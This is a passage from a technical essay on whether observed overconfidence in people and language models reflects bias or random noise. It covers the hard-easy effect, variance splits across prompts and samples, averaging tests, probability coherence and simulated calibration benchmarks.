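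Merkle concluded that the hard-easy effect can't help researchers choose between theories of confidence. That is true of the effect's presence, but its size can still help. Chance differences between tests shrink as the tests get longer, so linear dependency can't explain a large gap on a test with thousands of independent questions. They shrink more slowly if the questions are related. Juslin and colleagues point out that people use one cue for many questions, so a test may happen to include unusually many questions on which that cue fails.

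### Correcting the human data

Juslin and colleagues examined how much of the hard-easy effect would remain without these problems, using 17 representative question sets from their own laboratory. To correct for the ends of the scale, they simulated people with the estimated amount of random error and no bias, and removed the hard-easy effect that the simulation produced. To correct for linear dependency, they split the data from each set into two parts with different questions, so that luck in one part couldn't affect the other. They measured accuracy in one part and the confidence gap in the other, then swapped the parts.

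| Correction | Change in the gap per point of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 points | ±0.31 |
| Scale ends | −0.41 points | ±0.31 |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 points | ±0.27 |
| Both | −0.20 points | ±0.27 |

With both corrections, people would be about 3 points overconfident on sets where they got half the answers right and 6 points underconfident on sets where they got them all right. The remaining slope of −0.20 was not significantly different from zero. Juslin and colleagues divided the data using a method from a 1999 study by Joshua Klayman and others, which found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics after making this correction.

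The confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to +0.07, so the result is consistent with either no hard-easy effect or a considerable one. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. Their correction for scale ends has a further weakness. They estimated the random error by fitting a model in which people know exactly how good their cues are. If people overrate their good cues, the estimate of random error will include some of that bias, and the correction will remove it.

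A simpler check doesn't need the error model. Juslin and colleagues plotted the gap against mean confidence instead of accuracy for all 130 question sets in their review, and the slope was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the representative sets, the gap was near zero whether people were confident or not. In the selected sets, it stayed at a higher level throughout. This is what we would expect from the three-level example if people allow for their noise, because sorting by accuracy would then produce a strong effect and sorting by reported confidence would produce none.

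### Whether noise is an excuse

Brenner and colleagues accepted that the two ways of grouping give different pictures, but denied that the same data can show both over- and underconfidence. Mean confidence minus accuracy is a single number that doesn't depend on which variable goes on which axis. They argued that an index that changes sign when the axes are exchanged is the wrong one. The three-level example supports them on this, since the gap is zero by either method. Noise that only tilts the calibration curve can't explain why confidence is higher than accuracy over a whole test. But errors at the bottom of the scale and the choice of the highest estimate both raise the gap, so a positive gap on a hard set still doesn't establish a bias.

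Brenner and colleagues also gave the example of a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, when the lawyer wins only 75% of the cases given that estimate. The client has reason to be upset whether the lawyer always exaggerates or is just erratic. Lyle Brenner returned to the dispute in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of the model by Erev and colleagues. For someone who has to act on the reports, the answer is surely no. An artifact in the strict sense would disappear if the researchers measured better, but report noise is in the numbers that the client hears. If noise explains the lawyer's overconfidence, the lawyer's underlying judgment may be sound, but the advice is still misleading.

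Random error is a good defense against a charge of miscalibration only if we know how much error there is. Nobody observes a true judgment, and if the error can take any form, a researcher can describe almost any set of reports as calibrated judgments with errors added. Merkle makes the related point that the error term in such models can account for several systematic biases. Unlike bias, noise changes from one occasion to the next, so one way to measure it is to ask the same question several times. This is difficult with people, who remember their answers, and easier with language models.

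Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, developed a method for deciding whether overconfidence reflects a bias or only random error. Two of the three had helped create the original noise model, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fall short. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond what perfect calibration with random error would predict. Brenner and colleagues cite a 1995 conference paper by Dan Ariely and others that also found overconfidence, on randomly selected knowledge questions, after ruling out statistical artifacts.

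Juslin and colleagues were not persuaded by the study by Budescu and colleagues. They acknowledged that it corrected for random error, but still listed it among the studies that found overconfidence by using difficult questions, where noise and linear dependency would produce it anyway. They proposed a stricter test: a real bias should also appear on question sets where people get more than 75% right, because there the statistical effects work against overconfidence. In their review of two-option questions, they found no representative set with accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence.

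That is evidence against a large bias, but the test could easily miss a small one. They estimate that the ends of the scale alone should make people look about 3 points underconfident on a set with 90% accuracy. A person with a real overconfidence bias of 3 points would then show no confidence gap on that set and appear calibrated.

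## How much random error there is in a model's confidence

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, each in a fresh conversation, and measure the random error in its confidence directly. In the tests below, stated confidence typically varies by a point or two when the model answers again, but by about nine points when researchers change how they ask for the confidence. Neither figure includes errors that the model makes every time.

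### Splitting the variance

Suppose researchers ask a model several questions, word each request in several ways, and draw several samples for each wording. If every combination has the same number of samples, the variance of the stated confidence splits exactly into four parts:

$$\text{var}(c) = V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{question} \times \text{wording}} + V_{\text{sample}}$$

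The third part covers wordings that raise confidence on some questions more than on others. Here is an invented example with two samples in each cell:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 65%, 75% | 85%, 95% | 80% |
| Question 2 | 55%, 65% | 55%, 65% | 60% |
| Mean | 65% | 75% | 70% |

| Source | What differs | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Means of 80% and 60% | 0.0100 | 57% |
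| Wording | Means of 65% and 75% | 0.0025 | 14% |
| Question × wording | B adds 20 points to question 1 and nothing to question 2 | 0.0025 | 14% |
| Sample | Each sample is 5 points from its cell's mean | 0.0025 | 14% |
| Total | | 0.0175 | |

(With so few samples, chance differences also leak into the cell means, and a real analysis would subtract an estimate of them.)

*Brittlebench* (2026) similarly splits models' test results into terms for the difficulty of the item, sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation between prompts and runs from the effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Averaging over more prompts and runs reduces the random variation, but the effect of a fixed choice stays the same until researchers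 vary that choice too.

We can't tell from the split whether the overall mean of 70% is too high. If the model gets only 55% of such questions right, the numbers in the first table are 15 points too high on average, but none of the variances reflects this error.

### Measurements

In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families, on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the stated confidence. The first two comparisons below count only answers with the same meaning.

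| What varied | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Ten sampled answers to one prompt | 0 to 2 points, depending on the question set |
| Ten wordings of the request for an answer | 1.4 points |
| Seven wordings of the request for a confidence | 8.7 points |

The seven requests for confidence used different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%), different words ("probability", "certainty" and "confidence"), and phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Part of the 8.7 points comes from converting phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" counted as 95%, so no phrase could match a numerical answer of 100%. Confidence varied less in larger models than in smaller ones.

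These averages can hide rare but extreme swings. When the researchers asked a Mistral model in ten ways which element has the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers every time, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five. A standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.5, so an average standard deviation of 0.014 puts the average variance between 0.0002 and 0.007. That is well below the 0.02 that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. For the wording of the confidence request, the same calculation gives 0.008 to 0.044, so variation from this source could match or exceed the random error in people.

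Bigger changes of format can make a model's confidence reports almost unrelated. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. One reason is that 87% of the numbers were 90 or above, which left little variation to correlate. But the models' decisions also conflicted with their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

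*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models labeled 3,000 tweets as offensive or not. Presenting the tweets in groups of six instead of one at a time lowered mean confidence by 6.6 points. Repeating a single prompt showed little of the uncertainty in the labels themselves. The margin of error for the share of offensive tweets was 1.5 points from sampling the tweets alone, 1.6 points after adding variation between runs, and 11.1 points after adding variation between task designs.

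Token probabilities have no sampling noise, because in principle the model computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same prompt. In practice they can differ slightly. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes some variation between runs to floating-point arithmetic and unannounced model updates, and recommends repeated runs even at a temperature of zero. However, token probabilities are more sensitive to wording than stated confidence is. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the probability of the answer's tokens varied by about 5 points across the ten requests for an answer, more than three times as much as stated confidence did. Kim and Kang found much larger shifts when they changed the whole prompt.

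### Which variation counts as noise

It helps to divide the error in confidence into three parts. For question *i* and sample *s*, with the prompt held fixed,

$$c_{is} = r_i + b + u_i + e_{is}$$

Here *r* is the rational confidence and *b* is a bias that affects every question equally. *u* is an error that is the same each time the model is asked a given question, but varies between questions and averages zero across them. *e* changes from sample to sample.

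Repeating a question averages out only *e*. But *u* also acts as noise in a calibration study, because it raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others, which tilts the calibration curve just as *e* does. *u* also fits Dorst's noisy rational estimator, whose errors average out over many judgments. The variation between repeated answers is therefore a lower limit on the noise that matters for calibration, and a model's confidence may still be noisy even though the measured variation is small.

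A wording that raises confidence on every question is a bias for a developer who always uses it. For a company whose customers phrase their requests differently, the effect is closer to noise, since each customer's phrasing may raise or lower confidence. But if confidence is too high under every reasonable wording, the excess is a bias for everyone. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for example, mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. It stayed above accuracy in all five models when the researchers asked for a percentage in a differently structured prompt, and in four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points.

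*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the components of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that inflate its stated confidence. When the researchers repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence request, six to eight of the top ten components were the same. This is one small model on one question set, but that much overlap would be unlikely if the inflation were random error.

Rounding makes reported confidence coarser but adds little error. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, the error is at most 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points and a variance of 0.0002. Rounding can also hide noise, since a model whose underlying confidence moves between 88% and 92% would report 90% every time. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick strongly favor round numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the pattern changes on coarser or shifted scales.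 But rounding to the nearest 5% can't explain why stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100%, as earlier work cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found.

### The averaging test

If the errors in *k* repetitions are independent, the variance of their average is 1/*k* of the variance of a single one. This gives a way to tell noise from bias, because averaging should remove a distortion that noise causes and leave one that bias causes. With noise alone, the slope of the calibration curve rises toward 1 as *k* increases:

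$$\lambda_k = \frac{\text{var}(r)}{\text{var}(r) + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

The table again assumes rational confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100% and noise with a standard deviation of 14 points. It compares this estimator with one that has no noise and is always 7 points too confident. With only one answer to each question, nobody could tell the two apart by their "90%" answers.

| Repetitions averaged | Remaining noise | "90%" answers right, noise only | "90%" answers right, bias only |
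|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 7 points | 87% | 83% |
| 16 | 3.5 points | 89% | 83% |

About 20 repetitions may be enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each question 50 times with models that judge other models' answers, and found that repetitions beyond about 20 added little benefit.

Averaging any number of samples doesn't remove the errors they all share. If a model learned a false fact in training, it may be 95% confident in that fact in each of a thousand samples. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about averaging the predictions of image classifiers and similar networks for neighboring inputs. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between those predictions but not the errors they have in common, such as systematic overconfidence. In the notation above, averaging removes neither *b* nor *u*. If a calibration curve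 is still tilted after averaging many samples, the cause could therefore be an error that varies randomly from question to question but is the same in every sample for a given question.

Noise can also look like bias in this test near the ends of the scale. When an estimator is guessing between two options, averaging more of its reports only measures its inflated mean more precisely. That mean was 55.6% in the earlier example.

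When noise affects which answer the model chooses, researchers also need to be careful about what they average. In the earlier example with two equally likely options, this noise produced a confidence gap of 11.3 points. If researchers average each option's probability over 16 runs and then pick the option with the higher average, the gap falls to about 2.8 points. If they let the model choose in every run and average its confidence in those choices, the gap stays at 11.3 points.

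#### The test on people

*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) measured how consistent people's probability estimates are when they judge the same question repeatedly. It used 100 random pairs of the 50 largest US cities and asked 64 people how likely it was that one city had more inhabitants than the other. Each person judged every pair four times, twice as a true statement and twice as its false opposite, with the repetitions spaced far apart. The correlation between a person's repeated estimates averaged 0.66.

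This correlation implies that if people's judgments had been calibrated apart from independent noise, about 76% of the statements they gave 90% would have been true. Averaging two estimates from the same person should have raised that to about 82%. Instead, averaging barely changed the calibration curve, and the mean squared distance from the diagonal rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.047. This suggests that most of the overconfidence was not sampling noise. The 1997 study by Budescu, Wallsten and Au reached a similar conclusion by fitting an error model, but it used some of the same data, so the two results are not independent.

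Ariely and colleagues note that two estimates may be too few to show much improvement, and that people may have remembered their earlier answers, in which case they would have repeated their errors and averaging could not have removed them. Other studies found more benefit from averaging. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2008 experiment in which the average of one person's two estimates was more accurate than a single estimate, and a 2020 experiment in which averaging two confidence ratings improved them.

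Averaging two different people's estimates worked better, reducing the squared distance to 0.034. But this doesn't test for noise, because different people know different things. Ariely and colleagues also reanalyzed the answers of 60 Swedish students who were individually close to calibrated. The averages of all 60 students' estimates fell on the right side of 50% for 95% of the statements, up from 82% for individuals, but were clearly underconfident. Averaging the confidence of several different language models could have the same effect.

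#### Tests on models

Some methods already average a model's stated confidence over repeated answers, but there seems to be no published study of how its overconfidence changes with the number of repetitions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares two estimates of the probability that an AI agent would complete a task, one made before the attempt and one after. Using the lower of the two instead of the later one cut the ECE from 42 to 32 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 31 for a Claude model. We would expect this if the estimates were biased upward, since taking the lower one can only reduce confidence. But the two estimates used different information, so they weren't repetitions.

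### Whether noise explains incoherent probabilities

Another way to look for noise is to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For any two events A and B, the probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of A or B, must equal zero. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather in England. Sums like this one were usually above zero, and the excess grew with the number of added terms relative to subtracted ones. People's judgments show the same pattern.

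Noise that averages zero can't produce this, because the errors would cancel over many judgments. But noise can enter at an earlier stage. In the theory called "probability theory plus noise", a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with probability *d*. If the true proportion is θ, the average estimate is

$$E[c] = (1-2d)\,\theta + d$$

With *d* = 0.1, probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% become 34%, 26% and 50% on average. The sum is then 34 + 26 − 50 = 10 points instead of zero. A rival theory, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes that people remember the cases correctly but combine them with a prior centered on 50%. With *N* cases and a prior of strength β, the average estimate is

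$$E[c] = \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This is the same line if *d* = β/(*N* + 2β), so we can't tell from the averages which theory is right. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they see a parallel with how language models learn to predict text, but they acknowledge that the models' responses don't support one theory over the other.

The researchers also repeated each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%, as people's answers do, and larger models varied less. Both theories can therefore involve random error, but this error consistently pulls the averages toward 50%, and more repetitions won't remove that pull. It makes high confidence too low, so it can't explain why models are 88% confident and right 79% of the time.

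*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated noise from persistent incoherence in seven recent models. One question was whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from newspapers that might be careful or careless. The probability of closure should equal a weighted average of the probability if one newspaper is careful and the probability if it is careless, with each weighted by how likely that case is. Potash asked for all these probabilities in separate conversations and measured the gap between the stated probability of closure and the weighted average in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

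For part of the test, Potash used three wordings of every question. If σ² is the variance between wordings and *r̄* is a question's average discrepancy over the three, the mean square of the persistent discrepancy is

$$\langle\mu^2\rangle = \text{mean}(\bar r^{\,2}) - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in the average of three wordings. The last two columns of the table apply the 1/*k* rule to these estimates, assuming that further wordings would behave like the first three.

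| Model | Noise | Persistent discrepancy | Expected typical discrepancy, one wording | Expected typical discrepancy, 16 wordings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
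| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

Noise is larger than the persistent part in every model, so it explains most of the incoherence in a single set of answers. The persistent part was still statistically distinguishable from zero in GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, though the estimates are imprecise. Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise column combines the effects of wording and sampling.

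The persistent errors mostly differed from question to question, like *u* above, so no fixed correction would remove them. On average, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were slightly too high relative to its other probabilities, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were slightly too low. Potash takes this difference as evidence that the errors come from each model's training rather than from a shared way of estimating probabilities. This evidence is weak, because a general pull toward 50% can raise or lower direct answers relative to the other probabilities, depending on the question.

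Coherent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its other probabilities by 0.08 on average, but from the true probabilities by 0.34. Some of the 0.34 error arose because the model had to guess what number a word like "usually" stood for, and it could make the same wrong guess in every conversation.

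## Simulating the calibration curve of a rational but noisy estimator

Luck, question selection and random error can each move a rational estimator's calibration curve off the diagonal. Researchers can estimate their combined effect by simulating the test thousands of times, then compare the real curve with the simulated ones.

### Luck on a finite test

The simplest simulation assumes perfect calibration and adds only luck. If an estimator gives *n* independent answers with confidence *p*, the share it gets right, *T*, will miss *p* by an average of about

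$$E|T-p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy at 80% confidence is 80%, its measured accuracy would differ from 80% by an average of 4.5 percentage points with 50 answers and 1.4 with 500. In 90% of simulated tests, measured accuracy would be between about 71% and 89% with 50 answers, and between about 77% and 83% with 500.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) draws such ranges around the diagonal as "consistency bands". The method keeps the forecaster's stated probabilities, generates new outcomes as if those probabilities were exactly right, and redraws the curve each time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later article with the same main title, takes any part of the real curve outside the 90% band as a sign that chance alone isn't responsible. But a 90% range applies to one point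 at a time, so on a plot with ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has a 65% chance of at least one bin falling outside its range. The bands also assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order carries no information.

The choice of bins also makes the curve less stable. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got very different curves with nine, ten and eleven bins. Their method avoids this choice by merging neighboring forecasts only where the curve would otherwise fall as confidence rises.

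Luck inflates ECE even on tests with hundreds of answers. A calibrated model whose 500 answers are spread evenly over ten bins from 50% to 100% has an expected ECE of about 4.4 points, and it would take 5,000 answers to reduce that to 1.4. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated image classifiers whose true error they had set, and found that the inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated ones. The inflation can also lead to bad decisions. When they used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting a classifier's confidence, they chose the best one for only three of ten classifiers, compared with seven when they used a measure designed to reduce the inflation. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of the inflation, which may differ from model to model.

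The inflation matters less for a badly miscalibrated model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 questions and computed the ECE of a DeepSeek model on each. The mean ECE was 26.3 points with 50 questions and 24.0 with 500. For a nearly calibrated model, chance can account for the entire error. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 47 trick questions and reported an ECE of 4.4 points without reasoning and 5.0 with a medium amount of reasoning, a difference the paper treats as indistinguishable from chance. A perfectly calibrated model that was 80% confident in all 47 answers would have an expected ECE of about 4.7 points.

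### Dorst's procedure

Dorst's simulation also allows for random error and for what the observer learns from the score. It uses the parable of Bianca, in which each question has a coin whose bias represents the rational confidence in the answer.

Dorst first models how the researchers built the test, including whether an observer should adopt the rational confidence (Deference) and treat the answers as separate (Independence). For randomly drawn questions, Dorst starts by assuming both. The simulation then picks one coin per question, with biases evenly distributed between 50% and 100%, tosses each coin once, and plots Bianca's calibration curve. In the perfection version, her confidence equals the coin's bias, and the noise version adds a normally distributed error with mean zero. Dorst repeats this many times, keeps only the runs with about the same accuracy as the real test, and compares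 their average curve with the real one.

Bianca is calibrated over all runs of the perfection version, but she can look far from calibrated when only runs with a particular accuracy are kept. Her mean confidence is 77% in the runs where she gets 90% right and 72.7% in those where she gets 60% right. Runs with low accuracy tend to have both more weakly biased coins and more bad luck. Bianca can see only the biases, so her confidence doesn't account for the bad luck and she looks overconfident on these runs.

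The same figures follow from a short formula. If *t* is the rational confidence in an answer and *a* is the accuracy on the test, then

$$E[\text{mean confidence} \mid a] = a\,\frac{E[t^2]}{E[t]} + (1-a)\,\frac{E[t(1-t)]}{E[1-t]}$$

The first fraction is the average confidence in answers that turn out right, and the second is the average in those that turn out wrong. If biases of 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% are equally common, these averages are 78.9% and 63.3%, so confidence is 77.3% at 90% accuracy and 72.7% at 60%. Merkle analyzed the same situation, in which tests from a single pool of questions differ only by chance.

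### The study of American cities

To try out the method, Dorst recruited 200 US residents and showed each of them 20 random pairs of cities from the 20 largest in the country. They picked the city they thought was larger and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. One person failed an attention check and was dropped. Dorst then called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right, and hard if fewer were. The last column applies the formula above to the observed accuracy:

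| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | Confidence of a rational estimator at this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 points | 73.9% |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 points | 70.4% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 points | 77.7% |

The overall gap is almost the same as the 12.1 points Hoffrage found with the 32 largest American cities. The simulation accounts for about half of it. People were 5 to 7 points more confident than the simulated estimator in every row, which could mean that they were overconfident or that their evidence about large cities was stronger than in the simulation. Nothing in the data supports an even spread of rational confidence from 50% to 100%.

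Dorst compared the shapes of the curves instead of these averages. The real curves were flatter than those of the perfection version, so people were clearly not perfectly rational, but the real curves were still closer to the simulated ones than to the diagonal. For the noise version, Dorst had preregistered a range of 0 to 0.3 for the standard deviation of the noise, and a rule for choosing the best-fitting value. That value was 0.3, which brought the simulated curves close to the real ones.

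This result is weaker evidence for rationality than the good fit suggests. The best-fitting noise value was the largest allowed, so a larger one might have fit better. Noise of 30 percentage points is about twice the spread of rational confidence in the simulation, and its variance of 0.09 is more than four times the 0.02 that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. Dorst acknowledges that someone with this much noise is far from rational on any particular question, even if the errors average out.

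The simulation also produced too few low scores. Real accuracy on the hard questions was 45.2%, but only 183 of 8 million runs had an accuracy of 51.5% or less. Independent errors would almost never lower accuracy that far, so Dorst concluded that people's errors were probably linked. A second model allows for this by having Bianca visit archives that are not all representative. Coins in an archive can land heads more or less often than their biases imply, and the difference varies randomly between archives with a standard deviation of 20 points. This model produced very low scores much more often. The best-fitting noise fell to 0.15, close to the estimate by Juslin and colleagues, and the curves again fit well.

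Dorst had built the second model before the study but decided to apply it only after seeing the results, so this comparison was not preregistered. Dorst chose the 20 points for illustration, and describes all the results as preliminary and the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Whether the benchmark can fail

A benchmark with free parameters for noise and for misleading evidence can fit almost any calibration curve. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the expected accuracy of answers given with confidence *c* is roughly

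$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx \bar r + \lambda\,(c-\bar r) - \delta$$

Here *r̄* is the average rational confidence, λ is the slope (which falls as noise increases), and δ is how much misleading evidence lowers accuracy. One can match any straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 by choosing λ and δ.

Suppose someone has no noise, but their confidence is always twice as far above 50% as the evidence warrants. They are right on 70% of their "90%" answers and 55% of their "60%" answers. A rational estimator with an average confidence of 75%, noise of about 14 points and evidence that lowers accuracy by 12.5 points would be right just as often as this person at each level. The two have the same calibration curve, although the first is badly overconfident and the second is rational apart from noise. A good fit therefore shows only that the data are compatible with rationality.

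Results from other subjects can distinguish the two cases. In Dorst's second model, evidence is misleading about some subjects and too cautious about others, but right on average. If this effect had a standard deviation of 20 points per subject, its average over 25 unrelated subjects would have a standard deviation of only 4 points, whereas a bias would not shrink. The review by Juslin and colleagues comes close to such a test. Its 35 representative question sets had an average gap of 1 point, which suggests that people's confidence is about right across subjects, even if it is far off on some.

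Sorting questions by the answers people gave also creates some of the hard-easy effect. It would do so even if everyone in the city study were perfectly rational and had no noise. If any question that misled one of these people misled them all, the hard questions would show an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of zero. If each person's luck were separate, it would mostly average out over the roughly 21 people who answered each question, and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard questions would be only 3 or 4 points. The real gap of 29.9 points is between these extremes.

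People's errors clearly overlapped, since accuracy on the hard questions was below 50%. Typical hard questions were whether San Jose or Seattle has more inhabitants (San Jose) and whether Indianapolis or Columbus does (Columbus). But without knowing how much the errors overlapped, we can't tell how large a gap a rational group would have shown. Dorst's simulation doesn't settle this, because it selects whole tests with bad results instead of sorting the questions within each test. The figures for all questions together don't have this problem.

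Those overall figures fit a noisy rational estimator better than Dorst's simulation suggests. In that simulation, Bianca always guesses heads for simplicity, and noise changes only how sure she is. Dorst says this simplification doesn't affect the statistics, which is true without noise. But 30 points of noise would often make a person pick the wrong city. If the noise enters before the choice, and rational confidence is again spread evenly from 50% to 100%, mean confidence is 79% and accuracy is 67.5%. This calculation doesn't discard any runs, and its results are close to the real figures of 79.8% and 68.0%.

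However, it still relies on a noise level fitted to the same data, and a bias could produce the same two averages. The noise may also be implausibly large. If people made fresh errors of 30 points each time, two estimates for the same pair of cities would correlate at only about 0.5. Ariely and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.66 for pairs of American cities, which implies noise of about 21 points. The rest of the error would have to come from mistakes that people repeat. Alternatively, people may have remembered their first answers, which would inflate the correlation.

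Dorst's suggestions about ranges show how lenient the method can become. People's 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Amazon often miss the true value half the time, which psychologists call overprecision. A 90% range amounts to two claims, each held with 95% confidence, that the quantity is above the lower limit and that it is below the upper one. In the simulations, at most 75% of such claims are true on a hard test. The two claims can't both be false, so if each is false 25% of the time, the range misses 50% of the time. By this reasoning, a rational person could miss five times as often as expected, but only because the observer has already used the results to class the test as hard.

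### Longer tests leave less room for luck

Tests of language models are often much longer than tests of people. If rational confidence averages 75% and the questions are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy from chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875}{n}}$$

The table compares this with a test where the results of any two questions have a correlation of 0.02, for instance because the same gaps in the training data affect many questions.

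| Questions | Standard deviation, independent questions | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 points | 11.4 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points | 6.2 points |

(For other question formats, 0.1875 may change, but it can't exceed 0.25.)

An accuracy of 60% is 1.5 standard deviations below expectation on 20 independent questions, but 22 standard deviations below on 4,000. A simulation of the longer test would therefore produce no runs to keep. The formula for mean confidence would still give 72.7%, because it doesn't depend on the number of questions, but a rational estimator would practically never be in that situation. A low score on a long test is evidence that the simulation's assumptions are wrong. Rational confidence may have averaged less than 75%, someone may have selected the questions, or the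 errors may share a cause.

A large gap can rule out luck even in a fairly small group of answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports 3,020 attempts at forecasting questions by the model EF-8B. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. If that group had contained only 50 independent attempts, the standard deviation due to luck would have been 3.6 points, and the shortfall of 23 points would have been more than six times as large.

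Repeated attempts at the same question are not independent, however, because the question's outcome stays the same and the model usually repeats its mistake. Running a test several times therefore doesn't have the same effect as adding questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, averages each model's accuracy over three runs and shows the standard deviation between runs as an error bar. Those bars measure how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the score would change with different questions.

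Researchers can also remove luck in the outcomes from a test. Michael and colleagues compared confidence on life-expectancy questions with probabilities from life tables, so a gap between the two can't come from an unlucky set of deaths.

### A version with no free parameters

Researchers can measure noise in a language model directly and can often find out how a test was built. This makes it possible to fix the benchmark before looking at the model's accuracy:

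1. Ask the model each question many times in separate conversations and record every stated confidence. If the model is rational apart from this noise, its average confidence in an answer is the rational confidence.
2. For each question, simulate a right or wrong answer with that average as the probability of being right.
3. Adjust for selection by estimating *k*, the factor by which the test favors questions the model gets wrong, from the test's documentation and dividing the odds of a right answer by it.
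4. Choose one of the recorded confidences at random for each question and plot the calibration curve. Repeat this thousands of times to get an average curve and a 90% range.

This version keeps every run, regardless of accuracy, because the simulation also has to predict accuracy. It takes the spread of rational confidence from the model's reports instead of assuming one.

Suppose a model's rational confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and the test's documentation implies a *k* of 2. The columns use the two noise levels from the previous section, about 2 points for repeated answers and 9 points for reworded requests for confidence.

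| What the simulation includes | "90%" answers right, noise of 2 points | "90%" answers right, noise of 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 90% | 90% |
| Measured noise | 90% | 86% |
| Measured noise and selection | 81% | 75% |
| 90% range with 500 such answers | 78% to 84% | 72% to 78% |

If the model got only 65% of its "90%" answers right, it would be 25 points below the diagonal. The benchmark would account for 9 of those points with the smaller noise, leaving 16, and for 15 with the larger, leaving 10. Luck could explain only about 3 of the remaining points, so the remaining gap would be evidence of a fault in the model's confidence.

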